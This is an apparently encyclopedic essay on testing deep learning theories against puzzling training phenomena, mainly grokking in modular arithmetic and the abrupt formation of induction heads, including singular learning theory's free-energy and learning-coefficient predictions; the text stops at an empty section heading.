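# Using puzzling training phenomena such as grokking to test deep learning theory

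## What it means to test a theory on a puzzling training phenomenon

Deep learning is the practice of building software from neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that an automatic procedure tunes on examples. Nobody can fully explain why it works so well. Engineers still find most of their methods by trial and error, and they have no agreed theory for predicting what a given network will learn or when. There are many candidate theories, but they are hard to test because a large network is so complicated that someone can usually fit a plausible story to whatever it did.

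Some researchers therefore advise theorists to work on specific surprises. A *testbed phenomenon* is a surprising, reproducible training behavior that is small enough to study fully and that researchers can use to compare rival theories. Two common examples are grokking and the abrupt formation of induction heads early in training. *Grokking* is a sharp rise in a network's accuracy on new examples long after its accuracy on the training examples has become nearly perfect. An *induction head* is a component of a language model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or piece of a word) and predicts the token that followed it.

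### Training, and what a sudden change can mean

Training starts from random weights. Each step computes the *training loss*, a number that is higher when the network's answers to the training examples are worse, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers this loss. One step is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the weights, L for the training loss and η for the step size. The *test loss* is the same measure on examples that training never uses. When the training loss falls but the test loss stays high, the network has memorized the training examples without generalizing from them.

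Many training recipes use *weight decay*, which steadily shrinks the weights and so favors solutions with small weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a limiting case that isolates its effect. With vanishingly weak decay and unlimited time, training first brings the loss as low as it will go, then shrinks the weights while holding the loss there. So a network's weights can keep changing long after its training loss has stopped falling.

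Much of the work on these questions uses *toy models*, small networks trained on a simple artificial task so that researchers can analyze them completely. A common task is addition modulo a prime p, which means adding two whole numbers smaller than p and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. There are only p² possible questions, so a researcher can check the network's answer to every one. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability also look inside the network for a *circuit*, a group of components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

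People often call an abrupt change during training a "phase transition", which can be a claim about the shape of a curve (flat, then steep, then flat again) or about the mechanism behind it. *Singular learning theory* (SLT) is Sumio Watanabe's Bayesian theory of models in which many weight settings give the same function. In SLT, a phase transition occurs when the posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the data, switches from one region of weights to another.

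The shape alone is weak evidence for the mechanism, as a very small example makes plain. Take a network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and train it to return the input unchanged. Its loss is proportional to (1 − ab)². If both weights start at the same small value and the steps are tiny, the product u = ab obeys, in suitable units of time,

du/dt = 4u(1 − u),

which is the equation of the S-shaped logistic curve. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so while both are small almost nothing happens. From u = 0.01 the product needs about 1.15 units of time to reach one half; from u = 0.0001 it needs 2.3. An observer sees a plateau and then a sudden drop in the loss, and the cause is two parts that are useful only together. Whether a switch of the posterior also stands behind the drop is a further question, which the curve can't settle. The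 example belongs to the family of deep linear networks, where, as Simon and colleagues note, theorists have long known of sharp transitions.

The choice of measurement also affects how sudden a change looks. Accuracy counts an answer as wrong until it becomes the network's top choice, so it jumps where the loss falls gradually, and a logarithmic time axis makes any late change look steeper. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, calls grokking "a useful microscope for generalization theory" but advises against applying the word to every late improvement in a validation curve. It recommends also reporting continuous quantities, such as the size of the weights and scores for particular circuits. Such a quantity is called a *progress measure* if it changes gradually and tracks a capability before the capability shows in accuracy.

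### The argument for the practice

The advice rests on four premises:

1. The phenomenon is real and repeatable.
2. It is small enough to explain fully.
3. Rival theories predict different things about it.
4. What researchers learn from it carries over to other networks.

If all of them hold, a theory's success or failure on the puzzle is evidence about the theory's worth in general. Any one of them can fail while the others hold, and different evidence bears on each.

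A striking curve from one training run may be an accident, because training involves chance in the starting weights and usually in the order of the examples. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a call for a science of training, cite work in which even high-level findings changed with the random seed, the number that sets these random choices. Near the threshold at which an ability appears, runs can fall into clusters that generalize in different ways. The evidence for a real jump is stronger if the jump returns under many seeds and on continuous measures, and weaker if either change makes it disappear. These checks are much more practical with small networks. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher and one of Biderman's coauthors, complains in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that outsiders rarely get checkpoints (saved copies of the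 weights) from the training of a large model, and even more rarely get to compare two runs. Variation between runs is also useful, because an internal structure and a behavior that rise and fall together across many seeds, with everything else fixed, are probably linked.

Simon and colleagues are optimistic that a puzzling training phenomenon can be explained fully. An experimenter can record every weight and gradient during training, so the obstacle is complexity, and a toy model removes most of it. An explanation of the network's algorithm should hold up under intervention. Removing the proposed circuit should remove the ability, and keeping only that circuit should preserve it. Timing is further evidence, because a structure responsible for an ability should appear when the ability does. Biderman and colleagues describe an experiment on language models that suddenly develop internal syntactic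 structure just before their grammatical skill jumps. The experimenters shifted when the structure appeared and confirmed that it caused the jump. Biderman and colleagues also caution that two popular interpretability methods produce plausible-looking explanations even of networks with random, untrained weights. An analyst who doesn't test a method on such a network may accept an explanation that has nothing to do with what the trained network learned.

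The premise that rival theories make different predictions matters most, because a phenomenon that every theory can explain tests none of them. Grokking looks promising in this respect. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) sorts the theories available at the time into three families. Some explain grokking by the shape of the loss and the size of the weights, others by the slow formation of useful representations or circuits, and others by the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of networks whose internal features barely change. The paper notes that none of these theories could explain grokking in a Gaussian process, a statistical model that has no circuits to form, and then reports grokking in one. Testing theories on puzzling phenomena is meant to produce results like this, although a defender of one of the theories can reply that two different processes may produce the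 same curve.

Failed numerical predictions are harder to explain away. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) develops a simplified theory of how a network arranges its internal representations and uses it to predict how learning depends on training set size in a toy setting. Measuring this dependence can then rule out a rival theory that predicts a different one.

A failed prediction needs careful interpretation, because better experiments may later support it. Biderman and colleagues describe a case from research on memorization, in which researchers predicted that a model would be more likely to memorize text from late in training. The first experiments found no effect of order, but later ones with better methods found one. Both results were meaningful because the researchers had stated their prediction beforehand.

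Critics most often attack the premise that lessons from a puzzling phenomenon carry over to large models. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, object that grokking is mostly confined to small algorithmic datasets, while *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026) reviews work that reports it in image classifiers and text models. Even clear evidence of grokking in a large model would not establish the premise, which requires the same *explanation* to hold there. How much carries over may also depend on the level of description, since an explanation of a network's algorithm might carry over when one about specific neurons would not. In one comparison of circuits across checkpoints and model sizes that Biderman and colleagues cite, the high-level mechanisms stayed consistent while the neurons involved kept changing.

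Simon and colleagues expect a good theory of realistic networks to break down in many small or handcrafted cases, and they accept this in exchange for a simple picture of the cases that matter. On that view, a theory of language models could fail on modular addition and still be a good theory. They also mention the opposing view, that any complete theory must cover the simplified settings too. Theorists should say in advance which kind of theory they are offering, because otherwise they can count a success on a toy model as evidence for the theory and dismiss a failure as irrelevant.

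### Who gives the advice, and why

The most literal version is a July 2023 research plan, *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues proposed to understand a trained network through the history of its phase transitions, much as a developmental biologist understands an animal through the growth of its embryo. They chose transitions because examples were already known, because sharp changes are easy to detect, and because the structures that form in them might recur from network to network. They planned to spend the first six months on sanity checks. They would assemble a library of transitions, starting with a toy model they had partly analyzed and then induction heads, and test SLT on each. In networks already known to contain circuits, they would locate the transitions, examine the network at each one, and compare what they found with the structure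 at the end of training. They would then develop new measuring tools.

The theory being tested was SLT, and the bold conjecture was that most of what people loosely call phase transitions in training are phase transitions in SLT's strict sense. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the two appear different. SLT describes a distribution over weights, whereas a training run is a single path, and physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition for a single particle. They hope to connect the two through the loss landscape (the loss as a function of all the weights), whose geometry shapes both the distribution and the path.

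They also listed four ways for the program to fail. Transitions might be too infrequent, with induction heads as an exception and almost everything else arriving gradually. They might be too frequent for anyone to pick out the important ones. They might be too large, each involving so much of the network that the analyst would have to interpret nearly all of it again every time. Or they might be too isolated, so that understanding each one would still not explain the final model. The plan gives a substantial reply only to the "too large" worry, citing evidence that networks can learn well even when training is restricted to adjusting them in a few directions. Most of these failures could happen even if researchers understood grokking and induction heads perfectly, because the library of explained transitions could be accurate but unrepresentative.

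Readers disagreed about how much phase transitions matter to the plan. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, doubted that they should be central, because SLT might explain generalization whether or not they occur. She added that SLT doesn't yet explain how ideal Bayesian inference relates to the training procedure people actually use. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought the case for the plan was stronger than presented. He argued that transitions are the moments to catch for safety because they are where an outside observer's extrapolations fail. In early 2024, Timaeus, the organization that pursues the agenda, said its two main uncertainties were whether SLT is useful for realistic models and whether structure forms in transitions at all. A year later, it described the agenda as using SLT to trace how training data gives rise to behavior, a description that doesn't mention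 phase transitions.

Simon and colleagues give similar advice from the perspective of mathematics and physics. They say that much classical theory assumed data so simplified that its predictions became disconnected from practice. Interpretability researchers have since given theorists concrete targets, such as induction heads and the circuits behind modular arithmetic, where the link between the data and the learned mechanism is unusually clear. Mathematical work has followed. Simon and colleagues expect further progress from "theorists who take seriously empirical phenomena", just as physics has often advanced by building on discoveries from neighboring fields.

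Saphra's reasons are broader and don't depend on abruptness. *Interpretability Creationism*, her essay in The Gradient, argues that without a system's history it is hard to tell a pleasing story from a useful analysis. Her standard example is that some neurons in image classifiers respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Although these neurons look essential, they are leftovers from early training, and performance improved when experimenters prevented them from forming. Biderman and colleagues turn this outlook into a ranking of what understanding should make possible, from easiest to hardest: predicting a property of a network before its training ends, intervening when a run is going wrong, and designing a procedure that reliably yields the properties one wants. They treat these abilities as signs of progress, with explanation as the goal, since a curve fitted to past runs can predict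 well without explaining anything. Even a celebrated analysis of a toy model may rank low on this scale. Neel Nanda reverse-engineered a small network that groks modular addition, but his list of open problems in the field still included forecasting when a network will grok without using data from later in the run.

Nanda supports this kind of test, but with reservations. He argues that if the bold claims made for mechanistic interpretability's power to reverse-engineer networks are true, the field should be able to clear up mysteries in deep learning, and that trying to do so keeps it rigorous. But he doubts that understanding training dynamics is necessary for understanding the most advanced systems, and he worries that shallow insights could speed up the development of models that remain poorly understood. He allows that he may be wrong, for instance if networks turn out to be full of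 vestigial parts. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), he described the core aim as understanding the finished network. His grokking work had concentrated on the end state, and the story of training "just fell out".

By December 2025 he and his colleagues had moved further from toy models. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* leaves toy models off its list of settings worth exploring by default, because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that don't generalize. They are also skeptical of basic science without clear milestones. For projects that aim at understanding, they still suggest testing the hypothesis by deriving a falsifiable prediction from it and then running the experiment.

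## Grokking: a network that generalizes long after it has memorized

Grokking got its name from an experiment in completing tables. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) took operations that combine two symbols into a third. For each operation, they trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on part of the table and tested it on the rest. The operations included addition, subtraction and division modulo 97, several polynomials, and the composition of permutations of five objects. The network received every number as an unrelated symbol, so nothing in the input format indicated that 5 comes after 4.

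In the best-known run, a network was trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Its accuracy on that half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half barely changed before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level. Such runs need only one graphics processor, and Power and colleagues proposed the tables as "convenient testbeds for theories of generalization".

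The delay depends strongly on how much of the table the network sees. When it sees a large share, training and test accuracy rise more or less together. For permutations, at around 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing one more percent of the data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent. Weight decay more than halved the data a network needed, compared with most other adjustments. But the famous run used no weight decay, because the experimenters wanted to show how late generalization can begin. Theories that rely on weight decay have had trouble explaining that run's curve.

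### The algorithm inside the network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer, with weight decay, to add modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The trained network represents an input a by cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113) for a few whole-number frequencies k. For k = 1, these two values give a position on a dial with 113 marks. Adding b moves the position b marks further around the dial, and a full turn returns it to the start, as taking the remainder does.

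The middle layers combine the waves for a and b with the school identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113,

and its counterpart for the sine. The last layer then gives every candidate answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

summed over the frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

For example, 60 + 70 is 130, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113. With k = 1, the correct answer, 17, scores 1, but 16 and 18 score about 0.9985. Any other single frequency also gives some wrong answers nearly the same score as 17. With k = 14, those answers are 9 and 25, which again score about 0.9985. With k = 35, 9 and 25 score about −0.99, so adding the two waves nearly cancels their scores. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 17 scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong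 answers, 1 and 33, score about 2.59.

The gap matters because it determines how confident the network can be. The network converts its scores, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Its confidence therefore depends on how far the best score leads the others. To build a lead of 10, the network would have to multiply a single wave by about 6,500, but the sum of five waves by only about 4. Large multipliers usually require large weights, which weight decay penalizes.

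Both patterns in the weights and interventions on the network support this algorithm. The formula accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the logits. Nanda and colleagues found that the loss rose significantly when they deleted any one of the five frequencies from the output. The loss fell by 70 percent when they kept only those five, so the rest of the output had been slightly hurting performance.

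The explanation also extends to multiplication. Power and colleagues had pointed out that every nonzero remainder modulo a prime p is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying nonzero remainders is the same task as adding modulo p − 1 for a network that sees only symbols. But earlier analyses of networks that multiply had found many frequencies instead of a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the use of a Fourier transform suited to addition. With the version suited to multiplication, a few frequencies stand out, and the analysis shows that the network adds exponents.

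*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work in which different training settings produced different circuits for modular addition. A theory of grokking that depended on one specific circuit would therefore be too narrow even for this task.

### Gradual progress behind a sudden jump

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could measure its growth at every point in training. Their *restricted loss* is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output, and it falls as the circuit improves. Their *excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are missing. It rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit for answers that it had previously memorized. The two measures divide the run into three phases (an epoch is one pass through the training data):

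| Phase | Epochs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fall; test loss and restricted loss stay high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Training loss and test loss stay flat; excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall, the weights shrink |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly; restricted loss keeps falling, the weights shrink sharply |

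The general solution forms over 8,000 epochs while the usual curves show almost no sign of it. This counts against an early proposal by Beren Millidge that training moves at random among equally good solutions until it reaches one that generalizes.

Test accuracy stays low during circuit formation because the part of the network that memorized the training data is still active. On an unfamiliar question, it adds arbitrary scores to the circuit's correct ones. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes this interference as noise that badly hampers the general algorithm. Suppose memorization gives a wrong answer 10 points, the circuit gives the right answer none, and training moves one point at a time from the wrong answer to the right one. The network is still wrong at 6 to 4 but right at 4 to 6. If most test questions cross over at about the same time, accuracy jumps even though the network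 changes gradually.

The choice of measurement explains more of the suddenness in some cases than in others. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, prefer to track the loss rather than accuracy because training optimizes only the loss. They add that in tasks with numerical answers, accuracy depends on how much error the experimenter tolerates, so changing the tolerance can change the accuracy curve. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, cite an analysis of a linear model in which the scoring rule produced sharp jumps in accuracy even though the model had learned no new representation.

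That can't fully explain grokking in modular arithmetic. In Nanda's network the test loss also drops suddenly, and in Power's division run it rose until about step 100,000 before falling. The delay in that run is real, but much of the apparent abruptness comes from the logarithmic time axis. On a linear axis, the stretch from the first signs of generalization to near-perfect accuracy takes up most of the run.

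An analyst can compute the progress measures only after finding the frequencies that the trained network uses. These measures don't explain why the generalizing circuit takes thousands of epochs to replace memorization, and theories disagree about the reason.

### Circuit efficiency

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) treat grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit, which forms quickly, and a generalizing circuit, which forms slowly but is more efficient. A more efficient circuit produces larger logits from weights of the same total size. Because weight decay penalizes large weights, training gradually shifts weight from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one. In a simulation that replaced the circuits with two ready-made lookup tables, generalization was delayed when the general table was both slower to learn and more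 efficient. There was no delay when both tables learned at the same speed, and generalization never occurred when the general table was less efficient.

The theory's best predictions are about the amount of data. A memorizing circuit needs more weight to fit each extra example, but a general circuit already covers it. The two should therefore be equally efficient at some critical dataset size. The strength of weight decay should not affect this size, because stronger decay penalizes both circuits alike.

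Varma and colleagues predicted from this that a network could *ungrok*, or lose its ability to generalize. They trained networks on the whole addition table until they generalized perfectly, then continued training on a small subset of the same examples. When the subset was below a threshold size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. The prediction was risky. Networks often forget old skills when they train on new material, but these networks trained on nothing new, and the theory also predicted that the threshold would not depend on the strength of weight decay.

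The evidence from *semi-grokking*, in which accuracy rises late but only to a middling level, is weaker. The theory allows semi-grokking near the critical size but does not require it, and at least 6 of 200 runs clearly showed it at the end of training.

Varma and colleagues concede that their explanation is incomplete for grokking without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent itself is biased toward efficient circuits. That may be right, but their experiments don't test it. They also assume that the general circuit forms slowly and leave the cause for later work.

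### Delay without weight decay

Kumar and colleagues deliberately produced a counterexample to theories in which grokking requires the weights to shrink. They trained a network with one hidden layer to add modulo 23, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and it grokked while the total size of its weights grew.

Their own explanation concerns the features a network uses. A network that starts in the "lazy" regime behaves approximately as

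f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀),

where w₀ are its starting weights. It fits the data by reweighting the features it happened to start with. Later it enters the "rich" regime, in which the features themselves change. If the initial features suit the task badly, and there is enough data to learn better ones but not so much that the two losses fall together, the training loss falls in the lazy phase and the test loss only in the rich one.

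In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) had linked grokking to the size of the weights and induced it by starting a network with large weights. Kumar and colleagues use the same theory to argue that large weights matter because they make a network lazy, as does multiplying the network's output by a constant. The two explanations predict different results when the constant changes but the initial weights stay the same size. Reducing the constant removed the delay in a handwritten-digit classifier that *Omnigrok* had made to grok, and nearly removed it in Nanda's transformer. The transformer result is strong evidence for the theory because that network has a different architecture, loss and optimizer from the ones on which Kumar and colleagues built it.

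Nanda and colleagues, like many others, saw no grokking when they switched weight decay off. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found a cause in computer arithmetic. These networks minimize the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Once every training answer is correct, multiplying all the logits by the same factor lowers this loss without changing any answers. The gradient soon points largely in that direction, and the logits grow while little else improves. Prieto and colleagues attribute the delay to this growth.

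The growth can also stop learning altogether. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about one ten-millionth to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. When the right answer's score exceeds the others by about 16, rounding removes the other answers' contributions to the softmax total. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and training on the example no longer raises the right answer's score.

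Each claim had its own test:

- With 64-bit numbers in the softmax, the stoppage came later and test accuracy rose further. With 16-bit numbers it came sooner.
- A replacement for the softmax that grows linearly instead of exponentially let networks grok without weight decay, again while their weights grew.
- Deleting the part of the gradient that merely rescales the weights removed the delay. One transformer that was learning subtraction reached perfect test accuracy within 400 steps.

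So the apparent need for weight decay in these experiments came at least partly from rounding. This helps Kumar's theory, which had its clearest successes with squared error, a loss that a network can't keep lowering by scaling up its outputs. Prieto and colleagues accept that lazy training explains part of the delay, but add that the delay depends on how easily the network can memorize. When they encoded each number as a short random string of bits instead of a separate symbol, training and test accuracy on modular addition rose together. They leave open the question of why generalization is sudden when it comes.

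### Grokking where no circuit forms

All of these theories concern networks that develop new internal structure during training. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that grokking also occurs in ridge regression, a classical method that fits a weighted sum of fixed features with a penalty on large weights. Like the Gaussian process above, this model forms no circuits. It also can't become rich in Kumar's sense, because its features never change.

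The proof depends on having more weights than examples. With 1,000 weights and 100 examples, at least 900 independent directions in weight space have no effect on any training answer. Training quickly corrects the part of the weights that does affect those answers. The rest starts at random values that spoil predictions on new inputs, and only weight decay shrinks it, multiplying it by (1 − ηλ) at each step, where η is the step size and λ the decay strength. At the paper's default experimental settings, η = 1 and λ = 0.0001, this part takes about 6,900 steps to halve. As λ approaches zero, the delay before the network generalizes grows in proportion to 1/λ.

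Xu and colleagues present this as the first complete proof that a model overfits early, continues to generalize poorly for a long time, and eventually generalizes well. They note that no one has such a proof for the transition from lazy to rich learning.

The length of the delay is not a decisive test of a theory. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) derive a delay proportional to 1/λ for transformers and report a close fit across 293 runs. They attribute the delay to a large memorizing solution shrinking into a small one built from waves. But the delay depends on λ in the same way in ridge regression, which has no waves, so the fit can't show that the waves matter. They also argue that grokking requires the weights to shrink, but their proof assumes weight decay, and the networks of Kumar and Prieto show that shrinking isn't necessary without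 it.

The delay also depends on chance, so matching the delay of a single run is weak evidence for a theory. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained five copies of a small network that differed only in their random seed. Four generalized after delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth had not generalized when its run ended at step 400,000.

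Gning and Dohmatob draw the general lesson from another small model, whose inputs contain one faint feature that always reveals the right answer and hundreds of random ones. The model quickly uses the random features to fit most of the training examples. It learns the faint one slowly, through a product of two weights that follows nearly the same S-shaped curve as the two-weight network described earlier. A fainter feature takes longer to learn, and the delay doesn't require weight decay. Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, find another cause of delayed generalization in a linear classifier. The few training examples nearest the boundary between the classes push the boundary off center late in training, and it recovers slowly.

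These models can produce similar accuracy curves yet respond differently to the same change. In ridge regression, stronger weight decay shortens the delay within the range the theorem covers. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, it lengthens the delay, and enough of it keeps the model from ever reaching the target accuracy. Reproducing the grokking curve is therefore weak evidence for any one of these theories. For modular addition, the stronger evidence comes from interventions. Cutting the dataset, rescaling the output, and deleting part of the gradient each had the effect its proponents expected, so the delay there probably has more than one cause.

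## Induction heads and the test of singular learning theory

Induction heads also form abruptly, but early in training and in language models trained on ordinary text. Researchers can study the circuit's parts in a tiny model and then look for the same behavior in a very large one. Induction heads were therefore an early test case for singular learning theory (SLT) in the 2023 plan for developmental interpretability.

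### How two heads complete a pattern

A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in its input, and each layer adds information to these vectors. An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes a *query* from the current token's vector and a *key* from each earlier token's vector, then copies information mainly from the tokens whose keys match the query.

Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again, and treat each word as one token. Two heads in successive layers can complete the pattern:

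1. In the earlier layer, a *previous-token head* copies information about each token into the vector of the token after it. The vector at "Dursley" now also records that "Mrs" came before.
2. In the later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "Mrs". The query matches the key at "Dursley", because that key contains the record of a preceding "Mrs".
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" from there and raises its score as the next token.

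The same steps complete "A B ... A" with "B" for any two tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. A standard one-layer transformer can't carry them out, because the key at "Dursley" must contain information about "Mrs" that an earlier layer put there.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) identify these heads by their behavior. They feed a model a repeated sequence of random tokens and check whether a head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's score. This definition doesn't specify the circuit, and in GPT-2 they saw evidence of another circuit, in which the earlier head passes on the position of the previous "Mrs" and the later head attends one place further along.

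### A bump in the loss curve

*In-context learning* is a language model's use of earlier text in its input to better predict later text, without changing its weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads carry out most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They examined 34 models, each trained once, ranging from one layer to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

Their in-context learning score is the average cross-entropy loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average on the 50th, so a more negative score means the model gains more from the extra text. In models with more than one layer, the gap between the two losses grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 within a short window early in training. A gap of 0.4 means the 500th token typically gets about 1.5 times the probability of the 50th. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the loss curve had a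 small bump, the only place in training where the loss began to fall faster rather than more slowly. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

The new errors also fit the proposed mechanism. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the change made a model better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys". It also made the model worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" up to that point in the text. A general improvement in language skill would not explain that mistake.

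Two things that appear together may still have a common cause. Perhaps the models were learning at that point to combine heads across layers, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. To test the link, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could blend neighboring keys:

new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1),

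where training sets s between 0 and 1 for each head. This "smeared key" does the previous-token head's job, so one layer is enough for an induction head. If induction heads were the main cause of in-context learning, the whole improvement should move with them. If they were one cause among several, part of it should stay where it was. One-layer models with smeared keys did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than before.

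The strongest evidence comes from deleting heads in trained models. In small models built only from attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. It also eliminated much of it in small models with MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately. But in-context learning in those models can also come from interactions between the two kinds of layer, so the deletions are only suggestive about how much the heads contribute. Olsson and colleagues had no deletion results for their largest models and at most 15 snapshots of each one's training, so a coincidence in timing is less surprising there. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that met their definition of induction heads and also matched words across English, French and German. These examples make a larger role for induction heads plausible, but they don't measure how much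 of the model's in-context learning such heads perform.

The evidence is therefore causal for small attention-only models and mostly correlational for large ones. The abrupt change is better established than its explanation. It appeared across model sizes and, in the small models, on a second dataset. It did not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings.

One explanation for the abruptness needs no Bayesian theory. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reduces a similar circuit to two adjustable strengths, one for attending to the previous token and one for matching. The loss is nearly flat when both are close to zero and drops sharply once both are large enough. As in the two-weight network described earlier, each part is of little use without the other.

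### What singular learning theory predicts

To compare two kinds of solution, SLT compares the posterior probability of the regions of weights around them. A region's *free energy* F is minus the logarithm of the posterior weight it holds, up to a constant that is the same for all regions, so the region with the lowest free energy holds the most probability. For many examples, Watanabe's formula gives approximately

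F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where n is the number of examples, L is the loss at the region's best point and λ is the *learning coefficient*. Near a particular solution, λ is called the *local learning coefficient* (LLC), and it measures how complex the solution is.

The LLC, written λ, describes how quickly the volume of nearby weights with loss within ε of the best point shrinks as ε shrinks. The volume falls roughly like ε^λ. When λ is 5, halving ε leaves one thirty-second of the volume, and when λ is 20 it leaves about a millionth. A high LLC therefore means that the weights must be set precisely. If the loss rises quadratically in d directions, λ is d/2, and a direction that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. The network that multiplies by a and then by b has two weights, but only their product affects the loss, so its LLC at the solution ab = 1 is one half.

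The logarithm in the formula also comes from the volume. With n examples, the posterior concentrates on weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the loss at the best point. The volume of these weights is proportional to n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of n^(−λ) is λ log n.

Now compare a simple solution with L = 0.10 and λ = 5 to a complex one with L = 0.09 and λ = 20, using natural logarithms. At 1,000 examples the simple solution has a free energy of about 135 and the complex one about 228, so the posterior favors the simple one. The two are equal when

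0.01n = 15 log n,

which happens at about n = 14,400. Beyond that, the better fit outweighs the extra complexity. The switch is sharp because probability depends exponentially on free energy. At 13,000 examples the odds are nearly 180,000 to 1 for the simple solution, and at 16,000 they are more than two million to 1 for the complex one. Neither solution has changed in the meantime.

### Estimating the learning coefficient

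Researchers can't measure these volumes directly in a network with millions of weights, so they sample. Starting from the trained weights w*, the standard method takes small downhill steps with random noise added, while an extra term pulls the weights back toward w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*),

where β sets how strongly the loss restrains the wandering. If many directions leave the loss unchanged, the weights can wander without much penalty and the estimate is low. In a bowl, each constrained direction contributes about one half, as it should.

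In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who helped develop this research program, discussed how far to trust the method's estimates. They are accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where theorists know the true value. For language models, the true value is unknown. Murfet thought the absolute estimates for these models were probably wrong, but he had more confidence in how the estimates change over training.

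### Polygons in a toy model

The most exact test used a network small enough for theorists to calculate λ. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and reconstructs them. The network represents each input as an arrow in a plane, and in the important solutions the arrow tips form regular polygons. A pentagon represents five inputs and leaves out the sixth. A hexagon represents all six and has about 30 percent lower loss, but it fixes three more parameters, which raises λ from 7 to 8.5.

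The free energy formula predicts that the posterior should switch from pentagons to hexagons at about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior at many dataset sizes and found the switch between 600 and 700. This is good evidence that a formula for very large datasets can work at modest sizes. Chen and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions from the agreement below 400 examples, where their sorting of samples into polygons became unreliable.

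Ordinary training matched the theory less directly. It lingered at the same polygon solutions, and each sudden drop in loss came with a jump in the estimated LLC. But Chen and colleagues never saw training go from a pentagon to a hexagon, the switch that the theory had predicted well for the posterior. They suggest that a high barrier between two regions might prevent training from following the posterior.

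They therefore proposed a weaker link, the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*. Whenever training jumps between two solutions, the posterior should switch between the same two at some dataset size, but a switch in the posterior need not have a matching jump in training. Their analysis supported the hypothesis for all the jumps they observed except two, for which it was inconclusive.

Even a confirmed antecedent would not explain when a jump occurs. The training set in these runs was fixed at 1,000 examples, so neither n nor the posterior changed while the network moved from one solution to another. Something about the path of training must determine the timing of each jump.

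### Stages in small transformers

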